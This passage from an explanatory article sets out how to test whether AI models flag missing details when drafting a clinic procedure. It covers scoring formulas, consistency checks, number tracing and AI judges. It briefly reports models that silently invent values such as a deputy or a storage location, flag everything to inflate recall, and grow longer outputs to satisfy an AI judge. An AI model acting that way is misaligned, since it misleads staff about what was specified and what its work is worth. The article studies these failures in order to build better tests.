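Stated assumptions, placeholders and questions all count as flags, which gives four measures:

- **Material gaps flagged:** 4 of 8, or 50%.
- **Flags that were warranted:** 4 of 10, or 40%.
- **Silent values that were wrong:** 2 of 3, or 67%.
- **Blanks left after one round of answers:** 1 of 2.

If a request leaves out the temperature range but the model can look it up, the range doesn't count as a gap that needs a flag.

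The remaining blank, in draft 7, is correct because the clinic hasn't chosen an approver. It would be an error only if the manager had named one and the model had left the name out, so a tester should count the two cases separately.

That last measure also depends on who answers. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the user in 79 sessions. When the model proposed a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact needed to correct it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. A simulated manager who always supplies the missing name would inflate the scores in the last column.

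Two controls in ten is also too few. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, left half the tasks complete. Controls also let us measure the share of clear tasks that a model handles without asking anything, as in *When and What to Ask* (2026). If any flag counts as a question, that share in the table is one of two controls.

Ten drafts are too few to distinguish a good model from a bad one. If a model flags 4 of 8 gaps, its true flagging rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 84%. If it flags 50 of 100, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%.

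### Models that flag everything

A model could flag every material gap by putting a note on every sentence. To discourage this, Trinh and colleagues combine the share of gaps found, R, with the share of questions that were relevant, P:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

In their example, an agent finds four of five gaps, but only 8% of its 50 questions are relevant, so it scores 0.145. If we count flags instead of questions, the model in the table scores 0.44. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about the same on HiL-Bench, where it found 49% of the gaps and 40% of its questions were relevant. GPT-5.5 did best, with 53% on both measures.

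The choice of formula can change which model scores higher. When Mitsui had a model review programming requirements for unclear points, it found the planted gap in all 30 reviews. But it listed a median of seven points per review, and only 17.3% of the points were about that gap. If the other points were all needless, such a reviewer would score 0.29 on F1, well below the model in the table. On F2, the formula that *InsufficiencyBench* uses for legal questions, the reviewer would score 0.51, higher than the 0.48 for the model in the table.

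Some of those other points may have been real gaps that Mitsui hadn't planted, so a person should check extra flags before counting them as needless.

A model could also cover every gap with one note, such as "Check all names and times before use", that doesn't help the reader fill any of them. A flag should therefore count only if it identifies the missing item. Tang and colleagues use a similar rule, under which a general question such as "any other constraints?" gets no information from the user.

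Longer drafts can score better. *How2Everything* trained models to satisfy an AI judge without controlling length, and their procedures grew to 1.34–1.53 times the length of the reference while their scores rose. The tester should report each draft's length alongside its scores.

### Comparing several drafts of one request

The first automatic check needs no answer key: the tester runs the same request ten times and compares the values the model supplies. If four drafts name the senior nurse, three the medical director and three the practice manager, the request probably didn't determine the answer.

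Agreement among repeated outputs is much weaker evidence. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) had three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, write ten programs for each of several hundred task descriptions that were ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Depending on the model and the type of flaw, all ten programs behaved the same way on 50% to 73% of the tasks. On 23% to 55% of all tasks, the ten programs agreed and were wrong. For example, one task asked for the maximum of a list of whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude's programs consistently returned the largest number, whole or decimal, but the original tests required the largest whole number.

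If all ten drafts say "30 minutes", the model probably uses that value consistently, but this clinic's limit may still be an hour. Ten matching drafts are also weak evidence of consistency. At 95% confidence, they only rule out a different value appearing in more than about 26% of future drafts. The arithmetic is the same as for the 29 refrigerator incidents needed to discover a wrong deputy. Richter and Papadakis calculate that lowering the 26% to 1% takes about 300 matching drafts.

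Other tests also give reason for caution. According to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on hard science questions even when more than 80% of its answers agreed. Using different models should reveal more gaps. Mitsui cites a study of ambiguous programming tasks in which two programs by the same model gave different results on 28% of inputs, while two programs by different models did so on 57%.

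Differences between drafts can also lead to the wrong question. Suppose the ten drafts disagree about which logbook to use but all name the senior nurse as deputy. A tool that asks about whatever varies would ask about the logbook, not the deputy. Richter and Papadakis saw this problem when they simulated conversations based on such differences. The questions improved results overall, but often concerned side issues and left the main misreading in place.

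### Tracing every number and name

The second check requires every number and named role in a draft to come from the request, a named source or a marked assumption. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (Moghaddam, 2026) describes a system for official decisions that works this way. A model drafts a set of linked claims, and a fixed program accepts or rejects them. Each claim needs evidence from an approved source or a label marking it as an assumption that a person must approve. The program also rejects a draft that lacks a required step and returns it for repair with an explanation of what is missing.

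The two rules catch different mistakes. Tracing would catch "call the senior nurse" in draft 1 but miss the omission in draft 6, which has no name or number to trace. A list of required steps would catch that omission. However, a model told only "storage location missing" may invent a location, so the program should accept a placeholder as a present step. Otherwise it would repeat the fault of drafting rubrics that score an invented deputy above a blank.

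Moghaddam offers a design and worked examples but no experiment. The design guarantees that every accepted claim has attached evidence or an assumption label, though the evidence may be wrong or irrelevant.

Checking only that a number appears somewhere in the source isn't enough. Suppose the request tells staff to read the thermometer every 30 minutes, and the draft tells them to wait 30 minutes before calling the medical director. The number is in the request, but it belongs to a different instruction. In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues studied this problem in research papers written by AI agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. A check that only looked for the number anywhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of these.

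Zhu, White and colleagues (2026), in *NumTrace*, solve this by checking three things separately, and the same checks would work for the clinic:

- **Value:** does "30 minutes" match the source?
- **Binding:** does the source use it for the same thing, in this case the wait before calling the director?
- **Support:** is the source one that this clinic should follow?

When asked how many shares an investment group held, GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which it had copied correctly from a filing. But 256 was one member firm's holding, and the group held 2,854,645. Three leading models made this kind of error, attaching a correct value to the wrong thing, in 67.5% to 81.8% of their failing claims, including cases of correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs.

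A tester shouldn't rely on the sources a model gives for its numbers. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) found that roughly half of the passages that models cited as sources for their answers couldn't be verified. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) proposes that software mark a number as verified only after linking it to an authoritative source and running a fixed check.

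A number that can't be traced may still have a source. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a cautious checker that was right about 78 of the 85 numbers it approved, but it approved only about a quarter of the numbers they tested, and people could trace most of the rest. The clinic's tool should therefore send untraced values to the manager for review, and the tester should confirm that a value is unsupported before marking it as a silent default.

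### Finding out whether the model noticed

When a model fills a gap without saying so, readers can't tell whether it noticed the gap. Matsnev has agents report two numbers at each step: how likely the chosen action is to help, and how much the request leaves open. The second runs from 0, for a fully specified request, to 1, for one that lacks critical details. An agent can be confident in its next step and still report that the user left something out. If the second number reaches 0.5, the agent must ask for clarification.

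Across five models, this method separated incomplete tasks from complete ones better than methods that used a single confidence score, but it still missed many gaps. On household tasks with a missing object or location, GPT-5.1 asked for clarification in 48% of the incomplete cases, and 94% of its requests were justified. On shopping tasks, it asked in only about 11% of the incomplete cases.

The cutoff also matters. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 on the household tasks lowered GPT-5.1's figure from 48% to 4%, while DeepSeek's overall score improved. A tester would have to choose a cutoff for each model, using requests that aren't in the final test.

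Reporting uncertainty may also make a model worse at its task. Average task success fell from 28.6% with the simplest method to 27.0% with two numbers, though a difference that small could be due to chance. For drafting, it would be safer to ask for the draft and the model's judgement of the request separately, as Su and Cardie did with general-knowledge questions.

### Who marks the drafts

A large test would need AI judges, as *SpecEval* did, and their accuracy depends on what they must decide. Trinh and colleagues' judge only has to match a question to a recorded gap, and it reached 97% precision and 91% recall against human labels. In *How2Everything*, judges must decide whether a whole procedure contains a serious failure, and five models agreed with the majority of three people in 76.5% to 83% of cases. Each person agreed with the others in about 85% to 88%. A drafting test should therefore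 tell the judge exactly which item is missing.

Judging errors can make models look more alike than they are. Suppose a judge mislabels 20% of the drafts that flag a gap and 20% of those that don't. A model that flags 10% of gaps would appear to flag 26%, and one that flags 90% would appear to flag 74%. The difference between them would appear to be 48 points instead of 80.

Adding a second judge may not fix this. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites evidence that confident errors recur even across models from different companies. Changing the judge can also change the pass rate. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 research papers with a different model and setup, twice as many passed, although the ranking of the companies' agents stayed the same. A clinic could use such scores to compare two tools, but shouldn't rely much on a pass rate alone.

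Human markers need training too. In early trials for *How2Everything*, some people marked every departure from the reference as critical, while others missed obvious failures in well-written text. Agreement between markers was 0.273 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.593 after better instructions and a qualifying test. It was only 0.307 when the markers also had to agree on where the first failure occurred.

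For the clinic's test, two people could independently label a sample of drafts and a third could settle disagreements, as Trinh and colleagues did when they checked their judge. At least one of the clinic's labelers should be a nurse who would have to use the procedure.
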